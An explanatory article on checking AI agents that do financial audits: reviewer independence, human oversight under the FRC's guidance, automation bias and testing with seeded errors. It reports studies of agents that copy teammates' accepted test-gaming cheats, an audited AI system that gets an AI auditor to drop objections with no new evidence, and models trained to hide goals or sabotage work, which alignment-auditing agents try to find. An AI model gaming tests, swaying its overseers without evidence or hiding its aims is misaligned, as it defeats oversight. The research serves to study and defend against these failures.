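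Some shared errors may come from the question rather than the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that both were wrong in the same places, even when it used each vendor's more capable language model. Shared training could explain this, but so could criteria that rely on unstated conventions. If the claim does not define "proper approval", reviewers from different makers may all assume the same wrong meaning.

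### Choosing by measured errors

In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, a model's maker was a poor guide to whether its errors would differ from another model's. As single judges, a larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma had an error consistency of 0.78, while the two Qwen models scored 0.52. Gemma and the larger Qwen model were both reluctant to reach a verdict. For example, they would not confirm that two named men had received prison sentences, because the court report in the packet gave the crime and the sentence but no names. When Gemma replaced the larger Qwen model as the Tribunal's auditor, the Tribunal's verdicts were no more independent of the single judge's than before.

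The largest improvement came from pairing the larger Qwen model with the small, more decisive one as auditor. This raised the larger model's score from 156 correct verdicts to 186, a gain of 10 points. But the small model had reached 186 alone, at much lower cost, so an operator should first check whether a better judge would make an auditor unnecessary.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 150 errors planted in work by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64 of them, and one Claude review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85. The benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its having a different maker. In the 29 pieces of work that allowed a comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that chance could explain. A lightweight Gemini model did no better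 than Claude.

Song also reports that the scoring program compared the reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors, while most of the Claude reviews in this comparison were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. About 9 percent of the false alarms from other makers' reviewers reflected gaps in the reviewers' own knowledge, mostly claims that a real tool or feature did not exist.

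An operator should therefore collect cases that the gatherer got wrong, give them to each candidate reviewer, and choose the one that catches the most errors without raising too many false alarms. Overall accuracy is not enough to choose a reviewer, as the two reviewers with 80 percent accuracy showed.

### A fixed rule or calculation

A program that compares two dates does not share a language model's blind spots, and it gives the same result every time. Such a program is the best reviewer for any step that someone can define exactly. The rule should come from someone other than the gatherer, because if the payments agent writes the program, it may again check only whether the status is "approved".

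Rules also fail in ways a reader would notice at once. One claim Pavlíček and colleagues tested was that tourism makes up 24 percent of Kenya's economy. The figures in the evidence were 10, 10.9 and 8.2 percent, and in one version of the Tribunal both proposing roles and the auditor agreed that this refuted the claim. The program still did not reach a verdict, because one of its rules required the claim itself to state the period of any numerical comparison. Rules of this kind blocked 6 to 15 percent of all proposed findings. When a rule and a model disagree, a person should review the case, and the operator should count how often the rule was at fault.

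### What the reviewer should see

Even an independent reviewer cannot judge evidence that the gatherer never collected. Suppose 6 of the agent's 10 errors happened because it never obtained the decisive record, and 4 because it misread a record it had. A reviewer limited to the agent's file may not notice that anything is missing. If it doesn't, and it misses 20 percent of the other 4 errors, an average of 6.8 of the 10 get through, almost as many as with the reviewer who shares the agent's blind spots. The reviewer therefore needs the power to order new searches and should write the queries itself.

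The order in which the reviewer receives the material also matters. Pavlíček and colleagues hid the intended meaning of each quotation from their auditor because earlier research had found that a model moves toward a score it has already seen, even when its instructions tell it to ignore the score. A review of the payments work could go as follows:

1. The reviewer receives the original claim and the list of evidence that the plan requires.
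2. It receives the original documents and the search log. The program holds back the agent's conclusion, its notes and its reasons for discarding documents.
3. It writes down what the evidence shows and what is missing, and the program stores this answer.
4. It orders searches to fill the gaps.
5. It sees the agent's conclusion and explains every difference from its own.

The 48 queries for approved payments in the log still suggest what the agent expected to find, but the reviewer needs the log anyway to see where the agent didn't search.

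Reviewers also need to know where each passage came from. In another test, Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the real evidence with passages written for other claims. One claim was that a year as a vegan saves 365 animals, and one of the unrelated passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposing roles accurately quoted that passage against the claim, the small auditor accepted it, and the Tribunal declared the claim refuted. As single judges given unrelated evidence, the small model reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims and the larger Qwen model on 21.

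A full review can cost nearly as much as the original search. To save money, the operator can give the reviewer only the items the conclusion depends on most, plus a random sample that the program draws from the rest.

### When the audited system explains itself

Auditors normally let the audited party respond to their findings, and this is often right because the party may have a document the auditor missed. Rohit Krishnan's 2026 experiment, described in Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, tested whether an explanation without new evidence can sway an AI auditor.

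Krishnan created 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and disclosing a model's weaknesses. In each case, an AI system had made a decision supported by some evidence, but not enough to satisfy the policy. An AI auditor gave a private first verdict. In most versions, the audited system then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

In one case, a model had passed its overall test but performed poorly for small-business customers. The policy required the company to disclose such a weakness or have an approved remedy. The auditor noticed the gap. The audited system conceded it but argued that certification with a disclosure was reasonable and that later testing could address the rest.

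The auditor never wrongly called the decision compliant in the 25 cases without a reply. When the audited system replied, the auditor dropped its objection and found the decision compliant, sometimes with caveats, in 12 percent of cases, although the reply contained no new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish in place of evidence reduced this to 4 percent. The remaining failures all concerned the disclosure of weaknesses, and most occurred when the audited system could read the auditor's full reasoning and so address the exact point in doubt.

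The group without a reply was small. If the true rate there were also 12 percent, a result of 0 in 25 would occur about 4 percent of the time. All the cases were unsupported, so the experiment can't show whether the reminder also made the auditor reject good explanations.

Krishnan suggests that an auditor who objects that a point lacks support should drop the objection only if the other side supplies evidence or the auditor explicitly withdraws the requirement and gives a reason. Krishnan concedes that this is strict, because a good argument can change what the same facts show. Requiring a reason allows for such arguments and creates a record that someone else can check. For example, if the company says that managers approved the late payments by phone, the reviewer should keep the objection until it sees call records or notes from the time.

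### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also influence each other without trying to persuade. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass it only with a trick that the instructions forbade, such as writing the test's wrong answer into the code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them.

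Only 4 percent of the agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, but 94 percent did once they had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. In a controlled comparison, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, and from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

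An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Even a cheat labeled "rejected" showed them a method that worked. Agents copied the same code more often when it was labeled "accepted", so acceptance seems to have also given them permission. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82 percent did if the record showed it as accepted.

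These agents were writing code, and Vaid did not test agents that gather evidence. Still, an operator with many auditing agents should be careful with a shared record of past audits. If one agent treats the status "approved" as proof and the reviewer accepts its report, the next agent to read that report sees a shortcut that passes review. The operator can share the written rules instead of past reports and start each audit in a fresh context. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem in 70 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop the spread.

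### Two gatherers with opposite briefs

An operator can assign one gatherer to find evidence for the claim and another to find evidence against it, instead of adding a reviewer after the search. The best-known argument for this comes from economics. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider a decision maker who relies on others to search, cannot observe their effort, and can reward them only according to the final decision.

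A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the argument. One search is for evidence in favor of the claim, and another is for evidence against it. Each costs 1 unit and finds something 30 percent of the time. The decision maker accepts the claim if only favorable evidence turns up, rejects it if only contrary evidence does, and otherwise reaches no verdict.

Suppose a single gatherer earns a reward for any definite verdict. Searching for evidence on one side produces a verdict 30 percent of the time. Searching on both sides produces a verdict 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because evidence found on both sides cancels out. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the reward must be at least 1 ÷ 0.12, or about 8.3 units, to justify one unit of effort. The expected payment is 0.42 × 8.3, or 3.5 units.

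Now suppose one gatherer earns a reward only if the decision maker accepts the claim, and another only if the decision maker rejects it. Searching raises each gatherer's chance of a reward from zero to 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percent. A reward of about 4.8 units is enough to get each of them to search, and the expected payments add up to 2 units, which equals the cost of the two searches. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no reward for a definite verdict could persuade a single gatherer to do both searches.

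Developers train and score AI agents with rewards. If a developer rewards only audits that end in a definite verdict, an agent that has found approvals has nothing to gain from looking for evidence that might contradict them.

The argument is weaker when an operator can read the search log, because effort is no longer hidden and the operator can reward a neutral agent for running both searches. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to rewards that depend on the information provided and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, gives a reason to prefer a contest between two sides that does not depend on cost. Even if a neutral arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two sides, the contest is better because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on one of them. If the gatherer arguing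 for the claim could easily have obtained the approval dates but does not present them, the judge can count that against the claim.

Other economists have found conditions under which a neutral search does better. *Advocates* assumes that a gatherer can hide evidence but not invent it. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) lets the two sides misrepresent what they know and finds that a neutral investigation is then sometimes more informative. The possibility of misrepresentation matters for AI agents because they sometimes cite sources that do not support their statements. Che and Kartik (2007) show in *Opinions as Incentives* that an adviser who disagrees more with the decision maker has more reason to search but reveals less of what the search finds. They conclude that some disagreement is still worth having.

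Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, also point out that a contest gives the judge the most favorable evidence from each side, while a neutral search gives the average, and that neither is always better. Suppose that seven of the ten e-mail threads from the earlier example are favorable and three are not. A judge who starts from even odds and sees all ten gives the claim a probability of 86 percent. If each side shows only its best three, the judge learns only that there are at least three of each kind, and the probability falls to 43 percent. The judge should therefore receive both search logs and the full counts.

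Giving two agents opposite briefs also doesn't correct a blind spot they share. Two copies of the payments agent could argue about the missing approvals and never mention dates. The proposing roles in the Tribunal had little influence. When the researchers changed the models in those roles but kept the auditor, only 8 to 10 percent of the claims changed between right and wrong, about the same share as when the single judge voted five times on reordered evidence. But those roles worked from a fixed packet of evidence, so the study did not test whether opposing gatherers search harder.

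For the 10,000 payments, one neutral query that compares dates finds both early and late approvals, so a second gatherer would add little. Opposing gatherers are more promising for a question such as whether the company can pay its debts next year, where the evidence is scattered and an agent could stop at the first reassuring document. One gatherer would look for signs that the bank will renew the loan, and the other for signs that it won't. The gatherers should be different models, and the judge should open every document that either of them relies on.

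## What the human reviewer has to check

A person signs the audit report, however an operator divides the searching and judging among models. In March 2026, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published advice on how firms should check the work of AI tools. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is meant for the technical teams that develop these tools inside audit firms. In the accompanying announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC says that no other audit regulator had issued guidance of this kind and confirms that firms and the individuals who sign audits remain accountable for their quality, whatever tools they use.

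### Three risks to an audit

The FRC sorts the risks into three categories:

- Deficient output: the tool's output is wrong or incomplete. The payments agent's report of eight deviations is deficient, because it counts late approvals as proper.
- Misuse of output: the output is sound, but the auditor misreads it or uses it for the wrong purpose. For example, a tool may summarize the leases in a set of contracts, and an auditor may take this for a summary of everything in them.
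- Non-compliant methodology: the firm's own methods fall short of auditing standards even when the tool works and staff use it as intended. A firm would run this risk if it let teams drop their other tests because an agent had looked at every payment. The FRC warns that a tool may cover all the items but give less conclusive evidence about each one than a traditional test would.

A reviewer who asks only whether the agent's answer is right covers the first risk and misses the other two.

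The guidance also separates review from oversight. In a review, a person examines the tool's final output. Oversight happens earlier, at control points where a person checks an intermediate result, authorizes an action or chooses what the tool does next. For the payments agent, a control point after the planning step would let someone read its definition of proper approval before it ran any queries. Noticing at that point that the definition ignores dates takes a minute, while discovering the mistake from the finished report requires going back to the records.

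### How the contract-review example works

The FRC illustrates its advice with an imaginary firm that audits a company's revenue. Auditors usually test a sample of contracts to see whether the company recorded the right revenue in the right period. The firm uses an AI tool to pick the contracts where an error is more likely:

1. Preparation. The tool splits the contracts into passages and gives each one a fixed identifier, so that it can cite them.
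2. Extraction. A language model reads each contract and pulls out passages that may indicate risk. Some are indicators in themselves, such as a refund clause or a term longer than a set limit.
3. Evaluation. Other passages need interpretation, for instance to decide whether a contract contains several separate promises to the customer. The model evaluates them one indicator at a time, with a prompt that specialists have written for each.
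4. Risk score. A separate program combines the indicators into a score for each contract, giving some more weight than others.
5. Threshold. Contracts that score above a set level form the sample.
6. Testing. The auditor tests those contracts in detail and can see which indicators led to their selection.

In a made-up example, a refund clause counts for 4 points, a long term counts for 2, and the threshold is 5. A long-term contract with a refund clause scores 6 and enters the sample. If the model overlooks the clause, the contract scores 2 and nobody tests it.

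### When the model decides whether to call a person

The auditors in the example review whether the overall result fits their understanding of the company, but their firm does not require them to check each contract's classification. Apart from that review, a person looks at a classification only when the model flags uncertainty about what to extract or how to evaluate it, so this flagging does not catch confident mistakes.

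Suppose the company has 1,000 contracts, 100 of them higher risk, and the model gets 20 of those 100 wrong. It flags 5 of the 20 as uncertain, and a person corrects them. The other 15 receive low scores and never reach a reviewer, so a more skilled reviewer would not catch them either. The review therefore depends on the share of its own errors that the model flags, here a quarter. That share may differ greatly between models, as their tendency to guess did in the tests by Artificial Analysis.

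The payments agent might ask for help with an e-mail that reads "fine by me, I think". It would have no reason to ask about the 300 late approvals, since the query ran without problems and every entry had the expected status.

How well escalation works also depends on who reviews the flagged items. Choi and Xie studied accountants who work with AI-based accounting software. According to Stanford GSB, senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when it was flagged as uncertain. Less experienced accountants also sometimes underused the system's suggestions, according to CFO Dive. Audit firms often give routine checking to junior staff, so the people who review the items a model escalates may be the ones least likely to overrule it.

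The guidance lets firms schedule human checks without relying on the model's confidence. Under its general advice, a control point can also come when an intermediate result is ready, when the tool is about to take a certain action, or after a certain amount of time or activity. A firm could therefore send every fiftieth classification to a person.

### Testing, alertness and the threshold

The FRC offers three protections against the errors that nobody sees. The first is to test the tool on varied contracts before the firm certifies it, measuring how well it extracts and evaluates the passages. The FRC reasons that, because no person corrects individual classifications later, performance in testing is a "good proxy" for performance in use. That holds if the client's contracts resemble the test contracts. A tool that passed every test could still fail if a client's lawyers put refund rights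 in side letters. The firm also tests some deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the model refers them to a person, but this does not measure how often the model is confidently wrong about contracts that look clear.

Second, auditors testing the selected contracts have to watch for signs that the tool has sorted the contracts badly or that the unselected ones carry more risk than expected. For instance, an auditor may find a refund right that the tool failed to list in a selected contract, and conclude that it probably missed the same clause elsewhere. But the firm's tests depend partly on the indicators the tool found, so they direct the auditor's attention to those indicators, and an auditor who opens a contract because of its length may check little else.

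Third, the firm sets the threshold with the tool's measured error rate in mind, and a lower threshold brings more contracts into the sample. This helps with contracts just below the threshold, but does little for the contract with only 2 points, whose refund clause the model overlooked. To catch that one, the firm would have to lower the threshold until every long contract entered the sample.

The FRC can fairly reply that auditors who choose contracts by size or instinct also miss risky ones, and that they rarely read all 1,000. The guidance allows a firm to accept more errors from a tool if the audit as a whole still becomes safer, and other tests of revenue may catch what this one misses. The firm still needs to know how many risky contracts the tool misses at this client. It could find out by having someone read a random sample of the low-scoring contracts. If the tool selected 100 contracts,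 85 of them higher risk, and missed 15 among the other 900, a random sample of 60 from those 900 would have a nearly two in three chance of including at least one miss.

The human reviewer has to do much more in the guidance's other example, where a tool summarizes the minutes of board meetings and the auditor still has to read the minutes. The imaginary firm doubted that current models would be consistent enough for a lighter review. The difference probably also reflects how long the reading takes, because a year's minutes are much shorter than 1,000 contracts.

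### People who follow wrong answers

Automation bias is people's tendency to favor a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's technology board, complained that the FRC had buried the subject in a single paragraph of its guidance. The FRC does mention the bias in several places and tells firms to train staff in strategies for avoiding it, but it barely describes those strategies.

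The effect can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

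| Experience | When the AI's suggestion was correct | When the AI's suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got fewer than half the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The researchers simulated the AI, so the figures do not show how often a real product misleads its users.

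Seeing someone else's answer first seems to be a large part of the problem, and the label "AI" may not be the main cause. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers presented some of it as an AI's. Wrong advice lowered readers' accuracy whether they believed it came from a person or an AI.

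Shaw and Nave (2026), researchers at the Wharton School, gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some of them would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by 11.7 points, although about half its answers were wrong.

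In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0 percent in the group without pay or feedback. Reviewers in an audit seldom get such feedback, because a missed deviation may be discovered years later or never. Wharton's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) adds that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes.

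The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. Something similar may happen in AI auditing. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for failures in an AI shopping assistant with the help of other AI agents. They often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change, though that is harmless where the drafts were right.

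### Auditors who discount an AI's objection

Auditors can also give an AI's evidence too little weight. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's estimate when the contradicting evidence came from their firm's AI system instead of a human specialist.

*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, describes an experiment with 170 auditors from the four largest accounting firms, who had about four years of experience on average. They read about a bank that might have overstated its earnings by $28 million because, according to their own firm's evidence, it had set aside too little for bad loans. This evidence was attributed to human specialists in half the cases and to an AI system in the other half, and the reports were otherwise identical. When the bank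 had used a structured method based on market data, auditors proposed an average correction of $19.8 million if the evidence came from people and $11.2 million if it came from the AI. When the bank had relied on its loan officers' judgment, the figures were $22.1 million and $19.9 million, a difference that chance could explain.

The contrast between the two methods was no longer statistically clear when the researchers included 29 people who failed questions about the case. Only 4 percent of the participants had used AI on an audit, so auditors today may react differently.

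Follow-up studies suggest that the discounting depends on circumstances. Gies Business (2025) reports that Commerford and Ulla found that how a firm describes its AI's ability to adapt affects the discounting. Moone (2026), in *Study*, describes two experiments in which experienced auditors in the Netherlands received good advice from a specialist who had relied heavily on AI. Auditors who had just written about their weakest professional skill discounted the advice more than those who had written about their strongest. In the second experiment, according to ICPAS (2026), auditors who had written about their strengths also gave the advice more weight than a neutral group did. Because the advice was always good, the experiments can't show whether these auditors had become better at judging AI advice or only more willing to accept it.

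The two tendencies may reinforce each other in an audit. Accepting the agent's verdict saves work when it passes a payment, but when it flags one, accepting the verdict starts a dispute with management, which usually has an explanation ready. A reviewer who takes the easier course each time will trust the agent's passes and doubt its flags. No experiment here tested the two tendencies together, but a review should guard against both.

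### Four ways to check the agent's work

The reviewer can read the agent's report, trace its citations, redo a random sample of the work, or form a view before seeing the agent's answer. Here is what eight hours of each might achieve with the 9,640 payments that the agent matched by query, 300 of which had late approvals. The times are invented.

| Method | Work done in eight hours | Chance of finding a late approval |
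|---|---|---|
| Read the report | The whole report, several times | None, unless it reveals that the agent never compared the dates |
| Trace citations | 240 approval entries at two minutes each | None, if the reviewer confirms only that each entry reads "approved" |
| Redo a random sample | 160 payments at three minutes each | Over 99 percent, if the reviewer compares the dates |
| Form a view, then redo a sample | 30 minutes of writing, then 150 payments | Over 99 percent, with the date comparison already on the reviewer's list |

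The reviewer has to read the report to understand what the agent claims, and doing so can reveal contradictions. But it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's answer and reasoning without providing independent evidence.

Tracing citations catches invented documents and misread e-mails. However, it covers only the evidence the agent chose to cite, and a statement can be supported by its source without answering the right question. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that explanations can increase overreliance on AI, and that they reduce it only when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A citation that shows the approval date next to the payment date would therefore help the reviewer more than a paragraph of reasoning.

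To recheck a payment, the reviewer starts from the company's rule and the original records and reaches a verdict without the agent's notes. This is slow, so the reviewer can do it only for a sample, which a program should draw at random.

*Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces overreliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and of the US Military Academy made an identification, saw advice and could then change their minds. They switched to wrong AI advice at rates of 9.0 percent in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. These rates can't be compared directly with the 79.8 percent in the puzzles because the tasks and the ways of counting differ too much. The FRC similarly says that a review may involve forming an independent view, for example by listing a company's risks before comparing them with the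 tool's list. The reviewer's first view can be wrong, so a reviewer who disagrees with the agent should go back to the records.

### One day of review for 10,000 payments

The methods work best together. With eight hours, a reviewer of the payments report could divide the time as follows:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Write down what a proper payment has to show and which records would show it | 30 |
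| Judge 60 of the 9,640 payments matched by query, at three minutes each | 180 |
| Judge 25 of the 352 payments matched through e-mails, at five minutes each | 125 |
| Judge all 8 flagged payments, at five minutes each | 40 |
| Compare these verdicts with the agent's and investigate the differences | 45 |
| Read the report and the search log, and trace the most important citations | 60 |

The program should shuffle the 93 payments and hide the agent's verdicts, so that the verdicts can't lead the reviewer to approve passed payments without checking them or to find excuses for flagged ones. The reviewer should read the report last for the same reason.

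The 60 matched payments have about an 85 percent chance of including a late approval. One late approval is enough to expose the faulty query, and a program can then compare the dates for all the payments. The reviewer spends a larger share of the time on the e-mails because the agent had to interpret them. If it misread one in ten, a sample of 25 has about a 93 percent chance of including at least one misread e-mail.

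If all 60 are in order, the reviewer still cannot confirm the agent's figure of 0.08 percent. At the usual 5 percent risk, finding no errors in 60 payments rules out only error rates above about 4.9 percent, or 470 of the 9,640 payments. To rule out a rate of 1 percent, the reviewer would have to check 299 payments and find no errors, which would take about 15 hours. A firm that plans to cut back its other tests based on the agent's report should allow for that time. Rushing the checks is a poor way to save time. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, regular users of the chatbot solved only 12.1 percent of the puzzles on which it was set to give wrong answers, down from 20.4 percent without the limit.

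### Why the passed payments need checking too

Reviewing only the flagged payments can remove deviations from the report but can't add any that the agent missed. A reviewer who is short of time will probably start with the eight flagged payments, because they are few and management will ask about them. If the reviewer accepts explanations for three of them, the count falls from eight to five. This makes the report less accurate even if all three explanations are true, because the 300 late approvals remain among the payments that the agent passed.

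*Trusting the Tool* distinguishes two kinds of mistake people make with automated aids: following wrong advice (errors of commission) and missing problems the aid did not flag (errors of omission). A reviewer who checks only the flagged payments can catch false alarms but not the problems the tool missed. The contract tool has the same gap, because the auditor tests only the 100 contracts the tool selected, and the 15 it missed are among the other 900.

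Flagged and passed payments also call for different responses. To clear a flagged payment, the reviewer should require a document from before the payment date, such as a manager's e-mail, rather than accept a later assurance. If a passed payment turns out to be improper, the reviewer should correct the verdict, find out which step of the work led the agent to pass it, and have someone redo that step for every payment it affected.

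## Testing an AI auditor on cases with known answers

An operator who wants to know in advance how often the agent makes mistakes needs test cases with known answers. The operator can't learn much from past audits, because a deviation that the agent missed usually stays hidden. A reviewer can recheck a sample of payments, but this shows only how good one audit was, after the agent has finished it.

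### Building the cases

The operator can take a copy of records that people have checked thoroughly and alter it:

| Case | Change to the records | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded error | Move an approval date to two days after the payment | Deviation |
| Missing document | Remove the approval data and e-mails for one branch | No conclusion on that branch's payments |
| Contradicting document | Add an e-mail, sent before the payment, in which the manager withdraws the approval | Deviation, although the approval system shows an approval |
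| Clean case | None | Proper payment |

A seeded error is an error that the operator places in test material to see whether the auditor finds it. Clean cases are just as important, since an agent that flagged every payment would find every seeded error.

An alteration has to fit the rest of the records. If the operator changes a date in the approval system but leaves the old date in the automatic e-mail that announced the approval, the agent may notice that conflict without comparing approval dates with payment dates. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents in financial audits, reduced such conflicts by generating each fictional company's documents from a network of about 250 linked quantities.

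The answer key also needs checking. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, planted rule violations in logs of trades and other actions by AI agents. In the first version of the test, changing one number broke two rules, but the key listed only one. An auditor that reported the second violation therefore lost points for a correct finding. For a new version, Xue used only cases where a program that checked every rule found exactly the violations in the key.

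Cases that the operator considers clean can contain real problems. In *EAIR* (2026), AI auditors examined records of work by teams of AI agents. In one group of cases, every model that worked from the full instructions reported problems even where nobody had planted the target risk, because information about sources had been lost in the workflow itself. An operator should therefore investigate apparent false alarms before counting them against the auditor.

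### Three scores

A single success rate combines different abilities, so the operator should score them separately:

- Finding: in what share of cases did the agent open the decisive record? The search log shows this.
- Judging: when it had opened the record, how often did it reach the right verdict?
- Recognizing gaps: when the operator had removed the record, how often did the agent report that it could not conclude?

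Suppose two agents each work through 100 seeded errors and 50 cases with a missing record:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the decisive record | 95 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| Reported the deviation after opening it | 72 of 95 | 72 of 76 |
| Reported that a record was missing | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

Both agents caught 72 deviations. Agent A finds nearly all the evidence but misinterprets a quarter of it, so it may need a clearer definition of proper approval or a separate judge. Agent B interprets the evidence well but searches too little. It is also more dangerous than Agent A when records are incomplete, because it reaches a verdict anyway.

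Auditors who examined the AI workpapers in *FinancialAuditBench* found all three weaknesses. Some agents didn't find the details they needed in a summary of shipments and reported them as unavailable, although the full shipping log contained them. Some checked customers' payments against the company's own list of receipts instead of the bank statement. Others had to test transactions from after the year end but hadn't received them, and used current-year transactions instead of reporting the gap. The auditors also found a fourth weakness, in which agents added figures to a table without noticing that this changed the total.

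### How many cases a test needs

The sample size formula for payments also works for seeded errors. If an agent finds all 59 seeded errors in a test, the operator can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the agent's miss rate for such errors is below 5 percent. A test that allows one miss needs 93 seeded errors. As with samples of payments, the operator has to choose between the two tests beforehand.

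These figures apply to one kind of error. Suppose the operator seeds 15 late approvals, 15 approvals by the person who ordered the goods, 15 approvals above the manager's limit and 15 split invoices. If the agent finds all 60, its miss rate for that mixture is below 5 percent. But finding all 15 late approvals shows only that its miss rate for late approvals is below about 18 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/15)). To show that the miss rate is below 5 percent for each kind, the operator needs to seed 59 of each, and the agent has to find all 236.

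The number of clean cases needed depends on how many items the agent will examine in use. A test with 59 clean payments and no false alarms is still consistent with a false alarm rate of almost 5 percent, which would mean nearly 500 wrongly flagged payments in a ledger of 10,000. With 299 clean payments and no false alarms, the rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or about 100 payments. Clean payments are usually easy to supply, so the operator can include many of them.

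Repeating a case shows whether the agent is consistent on it, but only new cases show how it handles other errors, so running one case 59 times does not replace running 59 different cases. Huang and colleagues ran each model eight times on each of 45 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, passed 69 percent of its runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all eight runs on about 2 of the tasks. It actually did so on 20, and it failed all eight on another 6.

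### Agents that audit models with planted flaws

AI companies test auditing agents in a similar way, by training a flaw into a model and asking the agent to find it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes three agents with different jobs.

The first auditor Anthropic tested had to find the hidden goal of a model trained to keep that goal secret. It could talk to the model, search training data, and use interpretability tools, which examine the calculations inside a model. A single auditor succeeded in 13 percent of runs, partly because it tended to fixate on its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many auditors in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

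That is a large improvement, but if four independent investigators each had a 13 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 43 percent of the time. Combining "many" runs therefore did about as well as four runs would if someone could always pick out the right answer. In a real audit nobody knows the answer beforehand, so choosing among the investigators' conflicting reports is part of the audit.

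The second agent built tests for a behavior that a researcher had named, such as flattering users. In 88 percent of its runs, the test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for any worrying behavior. Its conversations revealed 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to find them.

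In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 56 models. They planted 14 behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to one country, in four ways, and trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

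With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. This rose to 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, in which a helper model wrote varied pieces of raw text and the target model continued them instead of answering as an assistant. Since every model had a planted behavior and the agent had ten guesses, these figures do not measure how often it would wrongly report a problem in a sound model. Anyone using such an agent in a real audit would also have to investigate up to nine wrong guesses for each right one.

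In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and used two models without this training for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to study the results, and classified all five correctly.

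The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost these findings when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehavior. In terms of the three scores, it was good at finding evidence and poor at judging it as a whole. The task was harder than usual in one respect, because the two clean models misbehaved more than the Claude models the public uses. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with one of those public models.

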